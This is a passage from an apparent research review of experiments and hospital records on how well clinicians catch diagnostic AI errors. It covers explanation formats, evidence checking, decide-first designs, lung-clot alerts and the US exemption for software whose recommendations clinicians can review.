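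| Lymph nodes in the chest and abdomen are enlarged | Scans | True |
| The spine has abnormally dense areas | Scans | True |
| Cancers often spread to these places | Medical knowledge | True |
| The mass by the eye could also have spread from elsewhere | Nothing in the case description settles it | Plausible but wrong |

A clinician who checked every stated fact would have found no mistakes. The argument for carcinoma fails at its last step and omits the years of blindness, which suggest a long-standing problem in the eye itself.

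When asked instead to explain its diagnosis step by step, GPT-4 diagnosed melanoma of the eye that had spread, which is essentially right. But one step is headed "Pathological Confirmation", and neither that step nor the case description gives any laboratory result from the eye that doctors removed. Checking the record in this case would therefore have exposed an unsupported claim alongside the right diagnosis but no false facts alongside the wrong one.

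This second answer also gives the diagnosis in its first sentence, before the steps, even though the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### Radiologists with three kinds of explanation

Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All typed a diagnosis for the same 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five diagnoses, or its step-by-step explanation. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

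| | Diagnosis, little or no explanation | Ranked list | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4 got right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

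The ranges arise because the researchers report cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI. It also outperformed the group that saw little or no explanation by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

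The figures suggest that the step-by-step group did better because GPT-4 got one more case right in that format and radiologists followed its right diagnoses more often. They followed its wrong diagnoses about as often with the steps as without them. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, radiologists agreed with a right diagnosis in about 74% of all answers in the step-by-step group and 67% in the group with little or no explanation. This seven-point difference is about as large as the step-by-step group's whole advantage.

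The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct (P = 0.016), so the extra correct case doesn't fully explain the group's advantage. This result is consistent with step-by-step explanations making good advice more convincing.

The radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to mistakes in the steps. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was faulty and 90.8% when it was correct. Every wrong diagnosis in this format came with a faulty explanation, so there was always an error in the explanation to find.

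The ranked list had the worst results when GPT-4 was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. That would have been harmful for the patient with melanoma. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in more cases in this format, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

The study used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot.

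### Lay people and primary care physicians

Researchers had long suspected that text might be more persuasive than pictures. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser et al., 2024) compared written explanations, heatmaps and both together, using an AI whose advice and explanations were sometimes wrong. Text alone led people to rely too much on the AI, and adding heatmaps reduced this over-reliance.

The skin diagnosis study mentioned earlier, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), had many more participants. One network diagnosed each photograph, and a language model then wrote reasons for that diagnosis, so the written reasons had no influence on it.

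In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified ten of the photographs correctly. The table shows how its help changed the participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
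| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations helped most when the AI was right, raising accuracy by 4.8 points over the prediction alone, and did the most harm when it was wrong, lowering accuracy by 6.5 points. At these rates, they raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose them even though they make the AI's errors harder to catch.

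The explanations seldom included a sign that was absent from the photograph. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and its explanation described the mole's two halves as not matching. A lay person could confirm this in the photograph but might not know that harmless moles can be lopsided too.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted bad advice. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

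But without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is somewhat better evidence that expertise protects people. The researchers called participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right, and more students than physicians met this definition (p = 0.037). Some participants who met it may have lacked skill rather than deferred to the AI, because someone who can't diagnose the difficult cases alone will also get them wrong. Physicians were more likely to be deferential when they saw the AI's text before making their own diagnosis.

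Physicians gained less from predictions with written explanations (17.7 points) than from predictions alone (25.8), though the difference was not significant. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08).

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested wrong written advice more directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three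 of the cases.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the harm where the advice was wrong. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, first-choice accuracy on the other three fell by about 29 points, to roughly 62%. Some participants who got those three right may never have seen the error, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

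The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad AI advice after a course in judging AI output. It can't show whether the written reasoning made them more likely to be misled, because no group saw the wrong diagnoses without it.

### Physicians who had to check the evidence

Many of the radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment barely looked at the chart of attributes. Physicians had to judge the evidence before they could continue in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study by the group that ran the melanoma experiments. The group built a system called CORA, which searches medical guidelines and a textbook, answers a multiple-choice question about skin disease and cites the passages it used.

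Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers. The researchers planted no errors, so CORA's wrong answers were real mistakes.

Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also let readers calculate the results separately for CORA's right and wrong answers.

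| | Physicians alone | Physicians with CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |

Physicians did worse on the cases CORA got wrong after reviewing the evidence than they had done alone. No group saw the answers without the passages, so it is unclear whether the passages reduced the harm.

Physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no passage supported CORA, but in only eight of the other 23, where they thought at least one passage did.

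Checking worked well when it revealed a problem, but in about half of these cases it turned up apparent support for a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. The argument for carcinoma had the same weakness, since its facts were all true but its conclusion didn't follow from them.

Physicians also rejected correct advice more often when no passage seemed to support it. When their first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they switched to CORA's in 93 of 121 decisions where a passage seemed supportive, but in only 17 of 50 where none did.

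Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated them more generously. This could explain part of the link between support and behaviour. The figures for wrong advice are also based on only 48 decisions.

Showing clinicians evidence without an answer would avoid some of these problems, because they would have no AI diagnosis to defer to. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) reports a promising result from a single radiologist, who became substantially more accurate when given reference material retrieved by an AI system.

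Other developers have asked physicians to review a whole medical note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a Google system called g-AMIE interviews the patient and drafts a structured note with a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A primary care physician can edit each part and must authorise the diagnosis before the patient sees it.

The physician can compare the note with the interview, which should reveal symptoms the system recorded wrongly but not symptoms it never asked about, since those are missing from both. The study assessed the quality and efficiency of this oversight, but a direct test of whether physicians catch errors would put wrong diagnoses into some notes and count how many the physicians released.

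### Checkable facts and persuasive prose

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a paper on deference to AI, argues against showing clinicians written reasoning because step-by-step prose makes a system appear to think. Users who also believe that AI is more capable than they are may then rely on its reasons instead of weighing the evidence themselves. The paper describes an earlier study in which some participants noticed that an explanation contradicted known medical facts but still trusted the AI, concluding that it must know something they didn't.

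Some evidence from physicians supports this view. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses shown, even though they contained a fair number of errors.

The paper concludes that developers and trainers should discourage people from asking models for reasons. For clinicians, that advice goes further than the evidence supports. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias. Xu's experiment with lay people comes close, but lay people often lack the knowledge to judge whether a sign supports a diagnosis. Spitzer's radiologists had that knowledge, and step-by-step text did not make them noticeably more likely to follow wrong diagnoses. Withholding all reasons would also remove the passages that helped Chanda's physicians reject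 some of CORA's mistakes.

The paper argues more convincingly that making explanations faithful wouldn't be enough. An accurate account of how a model reached a wrong diagnosis can still persuade a clinician to accept the diagnosis, especially if each fact in the account is true.

Clinicians might do better with the facts alone. A model could list the liver masses, the enlarged lymph nodes and the years of blindness, link each to its place in the record, and leave out the argument that connects them to a diagnosis. None of these experiments compared such a list with the same facts in fluent prose. Chanda and colleagues propose a related experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only concern the same topic.

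## Sleep recordings and other tests of when and how clinicians are asked to check

The physicians who used CORA had to rate its evidence before continuing. Designers can also choose when clinicians see the AI's answer and how much work they must do before accepting it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) varied both the display and its timing in an experiment with eight professional sleep scorers.

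### Marking brief awakenings

Sleep scorers read overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing, pulse and movement. They mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, and doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. In this experiment, a neural network suggested stretches of the recording where an arousal probably began. The scorers could accept a suggestion, ignore it or add their own marks. The network produced many false alarms because the researchers had set it to miss as few arousals as possible, expecting clinicians to reject the false ones.

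The opaque version showed only the suggested stretches. The transparent version also showed a curve of the network's confidence, the threshold for making a suggestion and the most likely starting point. For each suggestion, scorers could open a plot of the ten most influential signals, with dots on the data points that mattered most. A separate method estimated these influences after the prediction, so the dots were like a heatmap, not a bottleneck.

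The scorers either had the AI's suggestions from the start or marked the recording without them and then used them to review their work. Each scorer worked under all four combinations of display and timing, with a different recording for each. Accuracy combines the share of real arousals found and the share of marks that were real into a single score, where 1 is perfect.

| Version and timing | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Scorers' score divided by AI's | Median time |
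|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, from the start | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 minutes |
| Transparent, from the start | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 minutes |
| Opaque, as a review | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 minutes |
| Transparent, as a review | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 minutes |

Kraft and colleagues report that transparency improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI for review, based on the ratios in the fourth column (0.90 against 0.69). The scorers' own accuracy was only 13% higher with the transparent version (0.59 against 0.52), and it was slightly lower with that version when they had the AI's help from the start. The difference in ratios is larger partly because the AI happened to do worse on the recordings that came with explanations. A scorer who copied every suggestion would also get a ratio of 1, so a high ratio can reflect deference to the AI as well as skill, as the researchers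 acknowledge.

The results also depend on which marks are treated as correct. The table's scores use marks made at one hospital during routine care, and the network had learned from the same hospital's marks, so following the AI tends to raise a scorer's result. For the two recordings in the review sessions, the researchers also built a consensus from the hospital's marks and the eight scorers' unaided marks. Against that consensus, the scorers averaged 0.57 both before and after they saw the AI's suggestions.

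The scorers' marks changed a lot, which the average doesn't show. After the review, each scorer's list contained on average about 13 more arousals that the consensus supported and 34 more that it did not. The scorers rarely deleted marks. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers couldn't reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. The scorers also generally added more marks with the transparent version. This suggests that the explanations made the suggestions more persuasive, but the difference between the recordings could also be the cause.

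Some of those 34 additions may have been real arousals. The scorers' unaided marks agreed with one another only slightly more than by chance (0.11, where 1 is complete agreement), so the consensus is an unreliable standard. It also favours unaided work, because it includes each scorer's own unaided marks.

Reviewing did bring the total number of arousals, the figure doctors use, closer to the hospital's count. Scorers marked 43% too few when they used the opaque version from the start, but only 14% too few after a review with the transparent one. Timing had a significant effect, but transparency did not. The total can improve without better judgement, because people tended to mark too few arousals and the AI too many. Adding the AI's suggestions to a person's list therefore brings the total closer even if many of the additions are wrong.

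The scorers rated their trust in the transparent version at 8.8 out of 10 and in the opaque version at 7.3, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. They rated each version once, so the study has no separate trust ratings for the two timings. All eight said the explanations helped them check suggestions, but the comparison with the consensus gives little sign that they checked successfully.

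One scorer, who thought that the AI marked arousals "95% correctly", finished a session in five minutes by looking only at its suggestions and accepting nearly all of them. The AI performed well on that recording, and this scorer's total was the most accurate of the eight. In the review sessions, however, the scorer's false marks rose from 156 to 236, judged against the consensus standard. Skipping the check can work very well, but only on recordings that the AI marks accurately.

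The explanations did reveal a possible fault in the network. Clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves, but the network relied most on breathing and pulse. Scorers noticed that it used different data than they did, and one was surprised that it marked arousals while the patient was awake. These observations could help developers improve the network, but they are less helpful to a scorer deciding whether a particular mark is right.

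### Consulting the AI after or during diagnosis

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested two ways of working with PULSE, a system built on a language model. PULSE proposes diagnoses, searches the medical literature for evidence about them and revises its list. Its first choice was right in 47 of the study's 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease.

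Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then diagnosed them again after reading PULSE's output. Huang and colleagues describe the effect of the second step with two rates:

correction rate = wrong first diagnoses that the physician put right / all wrong first diagnoses

misleading rate = right first diagnoses that the physician changed to wrong ones / all right first diagnoses

The correction rate ranged from 35.4% to 47.2% among the five specialists. Huang and colleagues plot the misleading rate without giving its values, but report that it was lower than the correction rate for every specialist.

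Their other figures suggest a misleading rate of roughly 20% to 35%. Together, the specialists started with 142 right diagnoses out of 410. At a typical correction rate of 41%, they would have fixed about 110 of the 268 wrong ones, bringing the total to about 252. But they finished with between 200 and 225, so they must have given up roughly 30 to 50 right diagnoses.

Another three junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) saw PULSE's output alongside the case from the start. They recorded no diagnosis before seeing it, so how often PULSE corrected or spoiled a first diagnosis cannot be calculated for them. The published percentages do show how many cases each physician finally got right.

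| When physicians saw PULSE's output | Right when PULSE was wrong (35 cases) | Right when PULSE was right (47 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| After their own diagnosis | 0 to 3 | 37 to 43 |
| During their diagnosis | 3 to 14 | 27 to 41 |

The specialists who had diagnosed alone first ended up right in almost none of the cases that PULSE got wrong. Some of those cases may have been too hard for them. But the estimated misleading rate suggests that they also abandoned right answers, so committing to a diagnosis first did little to protect them from PULSE's errors. The five specialists scored between 48% and 56%, and each would have done better by copying PULSE every time, which would have given 57% accuracy.

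Physicians who saw the output during their diagnosis resisted more of PULSE's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. Huang and colleagues think these physicians treated the AI as one source of information among several and kept their independent judgement. This is plausible, but the two workflows involved different people, and half of the second group were residents, so the difference may have as much to do with the physicians as with the order in which they worked.

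### Displays that withhold a recommendation

Federico Cabitza's group in Milan has tried removing the AI's answer altogether. The group's two designs are the ones Ud Din and colleagues count as improving safety.

The first adds *friction*, deliberate effort that keeps a person from accepting an answer too easily. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. They first recorded their own diagnosis. The system then found three similar X-rays from past patients, two with the same diagnosis as the doctor's and one with the opposite diagnosis. It never classified the new X-ray. The doctor compared the examples and made a final decision.

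Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses. Eleven changes corrected an error and five introduced one, so 50 of the original 61 errors remained. Six of the ten specialists improved, but none of the six residents did, even though the residents rated the examples as more useful. The residents had started with higher accuracy (83%, compared with 76%), so they had slightly less room to improve.

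The second design gives evidence for competing diagnoses. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, call it "Judicial AI", because the doctor hears both sides and then decides. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 X-rays chosen for their difficulty. After recording a first decision, they saw two heatmaps, one for each opposing diagnosis. Experienced participants became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced participants benefited less, perhaps because weighing two explanations took too much mental effort.

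Neither experiment tested how doctors respond to wrong advice, because neither system gave advice. This rules out over-reliance on wrong recommendations, but doctors can still make new mistakes, as the five harmful changes in the first experiment show. Ud Din and colleagues also describe the rise from 78.8% to 80.9% as significant, but it was not. The two positive results for safety are therefore weaker than they look, and neither shows that clinicians became better at rejecting an AI's errors.

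Withholding recommendations also means losing the benefit of correct ones. In the first melanoma experiment, the AI's diagnosis alone raised clinicians' accuracy by about six points, far more than showing similar X-rays did here. The tasks and doctors were different, so this is only weak evidence of the possible loss. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) have designed a more direct test that compares a single recommendation with two formats that present competing diagnoses.

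Arguments for more than one answer may also help people learn. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested explanations designed around the mistakes people were likely to make. In an experiment with 628 participants, these explanations improved people's ability to decide without AI more than one-sided explanations did, without reducing accuracy. A clinician with better independent judgement should be harder to mislead, but the experiment doesn't establish that for medicine.

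### When checking is worth the effort

One possible reason a competent clinician might accept an answer without checking it is that people weigh the effort of a check against what they expect to gain. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023).

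The results fit the idea. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard enough that checking the AI's route saved a lot of work. On easy mazes, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the explanation saved them less work. Explanations that were harder to understand helped less, and people relied less on wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many explanations have failed in other experiments because they didn't make checking easy enough. Fok and Weld, who also use a maze as an example, similarly argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the user verify the answer.

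The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. A check is worth making when:

p × d × V > t

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, V is the time the clinician would spend to avoid one error, and t is the time the check takes.

Suppose an AI outlines the heart on an ultrasound image and gets the measurement badly wrong in 10% of scans. These invented figures compare inspecting the AI's outline with redoing the whole reading. They leave out false alarms and the time needed to correct a bad outline.

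| | Time per scan | Errors caught | Worth doing if avoiding an error is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the outline | 10 seconds | 60% | 10 / (0.1 × 0.6) = 167 seconds |
| Redo the reading | 60 seconds | 90% | 60 / (0.1 × 0.9) = 667 seconds |

A clinician who would spend five minutes to avoid an error should inspect the outline but not redo the reading. Over 100 scans, the inspections take about 17 minutes and catch six of the ten errors. If the system showed only the measurement, the clinician would have no quick check and would accept all ten errors.

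The advantage disappears if the display is slow to read. If inspecting the outline took 45 seconds, it would be worthwhile only for someone willing to spend more than 750 seconds to avoid an error, and that person would do better to redo the reading. Checking is also less worthwhile when the AI is very accurate. If it were wrong in 1% of scans, even the ten-second inspection would be worthwhile only for someone willing to spend about 28 minutes to avoid an error.

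The same reasoning may explain why about a third of Bogani's volunteers never corrected a concept. Someone who can judge an email in a few seconds has little reason to go through six concepts first.

It explains clinicians' behavior less completely. Doctors have strong reasons to avoid harming a patient, so V should be high, yet they still follow wrong advice. They may underestimate p after a long run of correct answers, or a full waiting room may limit their time for each patient. These reasons explain the sleep scorers less well, because they spent about twice as long with the transparent version and still accepted many doubtful suggestions. Their d seems to have been low. The plots took time to read but didn't settle whether an arousal had occurred.

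### Making people decide first

If people skip checks to save effort, a designer can require some of that effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some designs required people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs, called *cognitive forcing*, reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

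When a person decides before seeing the AI's answer, checking it is quick because they have already done the work and only have to compare the two answers. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. But the disagreement alone doesn't show which, and a person who believes that the AI is usually better may switch to its answer.

That may be why the benefit is less clear among clinicians. In the Milan mammogram study, wrong recommendations misled radiologists who had no heatmaps about equally often whether the recommendations came before or after the radiologists made their own decision. Huang's specialists abandoned correct diagnoses they had already committed to, and the sleep scorers added many unsupported marks to recordings they had already scored alone. But Xu's physicians were more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. Deciding first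 may help some clinicians, but it does not reliably protect them from a convincing wrong answer.

The sleep scorers' review sessions also took about twice as long as sessions with AI help from the start, whichever version they used. A hospital that buys an AI to shorten its waiting list may lose much of that benefit if every clinician must first do the whole reading alone.

People also tend to dislike the extra effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't. Six of the eight sleep scorers preferred having the AI's help from the start, and one said this made scoring faster and gave them more confidence. Clinicians who find a safeguard tiresome may try to get around it, for example by entering a careless first answer just to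 see the AI's.

Friction may also increase under-reliance, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. When the AI is usually right, even a small increase can cancel the benefit, because clinicians see many more right answers than wrong ones. The evidence for this is mixed. In Huang's study, specialists who decided first rejected fewer of PULSE's right answers than physicians who saw its output from the start, so the main difficulty after committing to an answer was sticking with it when PULSE was wrong.

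As a compromise, Kraft and colleagues suggest that scorers use the AI's help from the start for routine recordings, but score alone first for complex cases, audits and training. This would limit the extra time, but someone has to recognise a complex case before reading it. An AI error on a recording that looks routine would get the quicker, less careful check.

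## Routine hospital use and the rules that assume clinicians check

Most clinicians in these experiments knew that researchers would score their answers, and many encountered more AI errors in one sitting than they would in months at work. Hospital records can show how doctors use an AI over several years, but they seldom show which of its answers were wrong.

### Lung scans with and without an alert

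In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 CT scans read by 389 radiologists at one large US health system. Doctors ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The system's hospitals introduced a commercial AI between August 2019 and July 2022. Nearly half of the scans date from before the AI, and 187 radiologists read the other 62,915.

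When the AI detects a clot, the radiologist sees an orange alert and a preview of the key slice, with a heatmap over the suspicious area. If it detects none, a grey marker appears. A clot shows up as a dark patch inside a bright vessel, so the radiologist can check the highlighted area on the scan, as with the boxes on Bernstein's chest X-rays. The hospitals didn't compare alerts with and without the heatmap, so its effect is unknown.

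The table shows what happened in every 1,000 scans after the AI arrived.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI flagged nothing | 16 | 878 |

On average, radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it didn't (these averages count every radiologist equally). They also diagnosed 16 clots per 1,000 scans that the AI had not flagged, about 15% of all the clots they diagnosed. If those diagnoses were right, radiologists were still searching at least some of the scans that came without an alert.

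The clinicians rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% in the second, after which the rate stayed roughly level.

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Part of this spread is probably chance, because the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month. At roughly seven flags a year, one extra rejection would raise a radiologist's yearly rate by 14 percentage points. Women rejected a smaller share of flags than men (11.6% against 18.0%, p = 0.037), and years of experience made no clear difference.

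### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI, for example by seeing what happened to patients whose flags they had rejected. The tool may also have become easier to use. The developer improved its integration with the radiologists' reading software during these years, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say its core functions stayed the same. Or the radiologists may have become less vigilant and started accepting flags they would once have questioned. Some may also have worried about being blamed for dismissing a clot the AI had flagged.

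To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to know how many of the flags were correct, and they had no independent verdict on each scan. This invented example shows why that matters:

| Correct flags out of 100 | Radiologist rejects 30 | Radiologist rejects 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | Dismisses at least 18 real clots | Could be right every time |
| 70 | Could be right every time | Accepts at least 18 false alarms |

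The fall from 30 rejections to 12 per 100 flags could be a great improvement if 88 of those flags are correct. But if only 70 are correct, it means radiologists have begun to diagnose clots that aren't there, and patients may get blood thinners they don't need.

The overall diagnosis rate is weak evidence for the better-tool explanation. If the AI had flagged the same share of scans throughout, the fall in rejections should have added nearly two clot diagnoses per 100 scans, but the monthly rate shows no clear change. Perhaps the AI raised fewer false alarms in later years. However, the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, so a two-point change would be easy to miss.

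The software also recorded when radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's key image, a rough measure of who looked at its evidence. The quarter of radiologists who did this least (for 8% of alerts) and the quarter who did it most (45%) both accepted about 81% of flags, while a group in between (26%) accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypassed the AI, while the most engaged examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. This explanation is plausible, but a radiologist can inspect a suspected clot on the full scan without moving the cursor over the key image, and the records don't show whether those who did so most often made better decisions.

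### Patients who had a second scan

Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan within 30 days, which limits how well these scans can show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. The published percentages imply that this group included about 26 patients whose AI flag the radiologist had rejected and 48 whose clot only the radiologist had found.

Among the 26 patients with a rejected flag, the AI and the radiologist agreed on the second scan that 17 had no clot and eight had one. The radiologist may have missed these eight patients' clots on the first scan, or the clots may have formed later.

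Of the 48 patients in whom only the radiologist had found a clot, 26 had no clot on the second scan according to both the radiologist and the AI. The first diagnosis may still have been right, since clots can dissolve with treatment. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of the follow-ups. In another 15 of the 48, the radiologist diagnosed a clot again and the AI again did not. The AI may have missed a clot both times, or a radiologist who had read the earlier report could have repeated an earlier mistake.

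Patients who return for a second scan are not typical either, because their doctors usually have some reason to worry. The follow-ups therefore provide little evidence about the thousands of scans on which radiologists and the AI agreed, including any on which both missed a clot.

The death rate stayed about the same after the AI was introduced. That is reassuring, but the death rate is an insensitive measure of how well clinicians check the AI's output, because most patients scanned for a clot don't have one and many of those who die have other serious illnesses.

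### Heatmaps in an emergency department

Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave emergency physicians an AI's predictions and heatmaps as they read chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia in their normal work. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate.

In Jabbour's trial, by contrast, biased predictions swayed clinicians. Physicians treating real patients may give an AI less weight than people working through written cases do. But the lack of change could also mean that the AI mostly agreed with what the physicians already thought. If they ignored the AI, they avoided its errors but got no benefit from its correct answers or heatmaps.

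Only four of the 51 studies in the review took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and their results differ. Liu and colleagues reported better diagnoses at three centres where clinicians used a real-time AI with explanations to grade narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound. The review found no study that followed clinicians long enough to see whether their use of explanations changed. The lung-clot records suggest that longer follow-up matters, because radiologists rejected flags more than twice as often in the first year as they did later.

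### How hospital work differs from a reader study

Researchers often add difficult cases or AI errors to a reader study, because otherwise they would need thousands of scans to see enough of them. Despite its title, *PancDS in Real‐World Practice* describes a controlled study, not live clinical work. Nine radiologists read 110 scans, half showing pancreatic cancer and half showing an inflamed mass that resembles it.

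AI errors are much rarer in routine hospital use than in reader studies. At the rates in the lung-clot study, the median radiologist would reject about one flag a year, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in one experiment. If clinicians become less watchful when errors are rare, reader studies will overestimate how many errors they catch in practice.

The display may not prompt clinicians to look more closely when they need to. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

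Clinicians at work also have other patients waiting and colleagues phoning them. In the lung-clot study, the alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so it could interrupt the search and draw attention to one spot. A radiologist who takes a phone call halfway through a scan may come back to find the AI's answer already on the screen.

The lung-clot records contain only limited evidence about the effect of these pressures. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags during the day and 15.4% at night, a difference that could be due to chance. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed close to 3.6 hours while the number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled. But this time includes waiting for the scan, so it can't show whether radiologists spent less time reading each scan.

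Some things make checking easier in a hospital than in a study. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care doctors looked for collapsed lungs on X-rays without any other information about the patients. At the bedside, they could have listened to the patient's chest or ordered another scan. Information like this can expose an AI's mistake even when its display looks convincing.

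Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians are reassured when an AI raises no alert, especially when they are short of time. They call this "AI Omission Trust". If a radiologist then misses a tumour, the hospital's records will show a human error but not the AI's influence. Karraz and Shahin present no new data, but their argument fits the mammogram experiment in which readers caught fewer cancers when the software had left them unmarked.

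They also argue that making clinicians commit to a decision first can't help here, because without an alert there is no point at which to ask for that decision. That seems too pessimistic, since a hospital could require an independent reading before the software shows any result, including a negative one. Whether clinicians can check a negative result also depends on the type of display. The lung-clot tool shows no evidence for a negative result, but a retinal tissue map labels the whole scan whether or not it contains disease, so a clinician can at least inspect the area where the AI found nothing.

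### The US exemption for software that clinicians can review

Whether US law regulates decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions, which the US Food and Drug Administration explains in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One is that developers must intend the software to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

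Another condition excludes software that analyses medical images or signals such as heart recordings. The AI systems for retinal scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin images therefore remain regulated devices, no matter how clearly they show their intermediate outputs.

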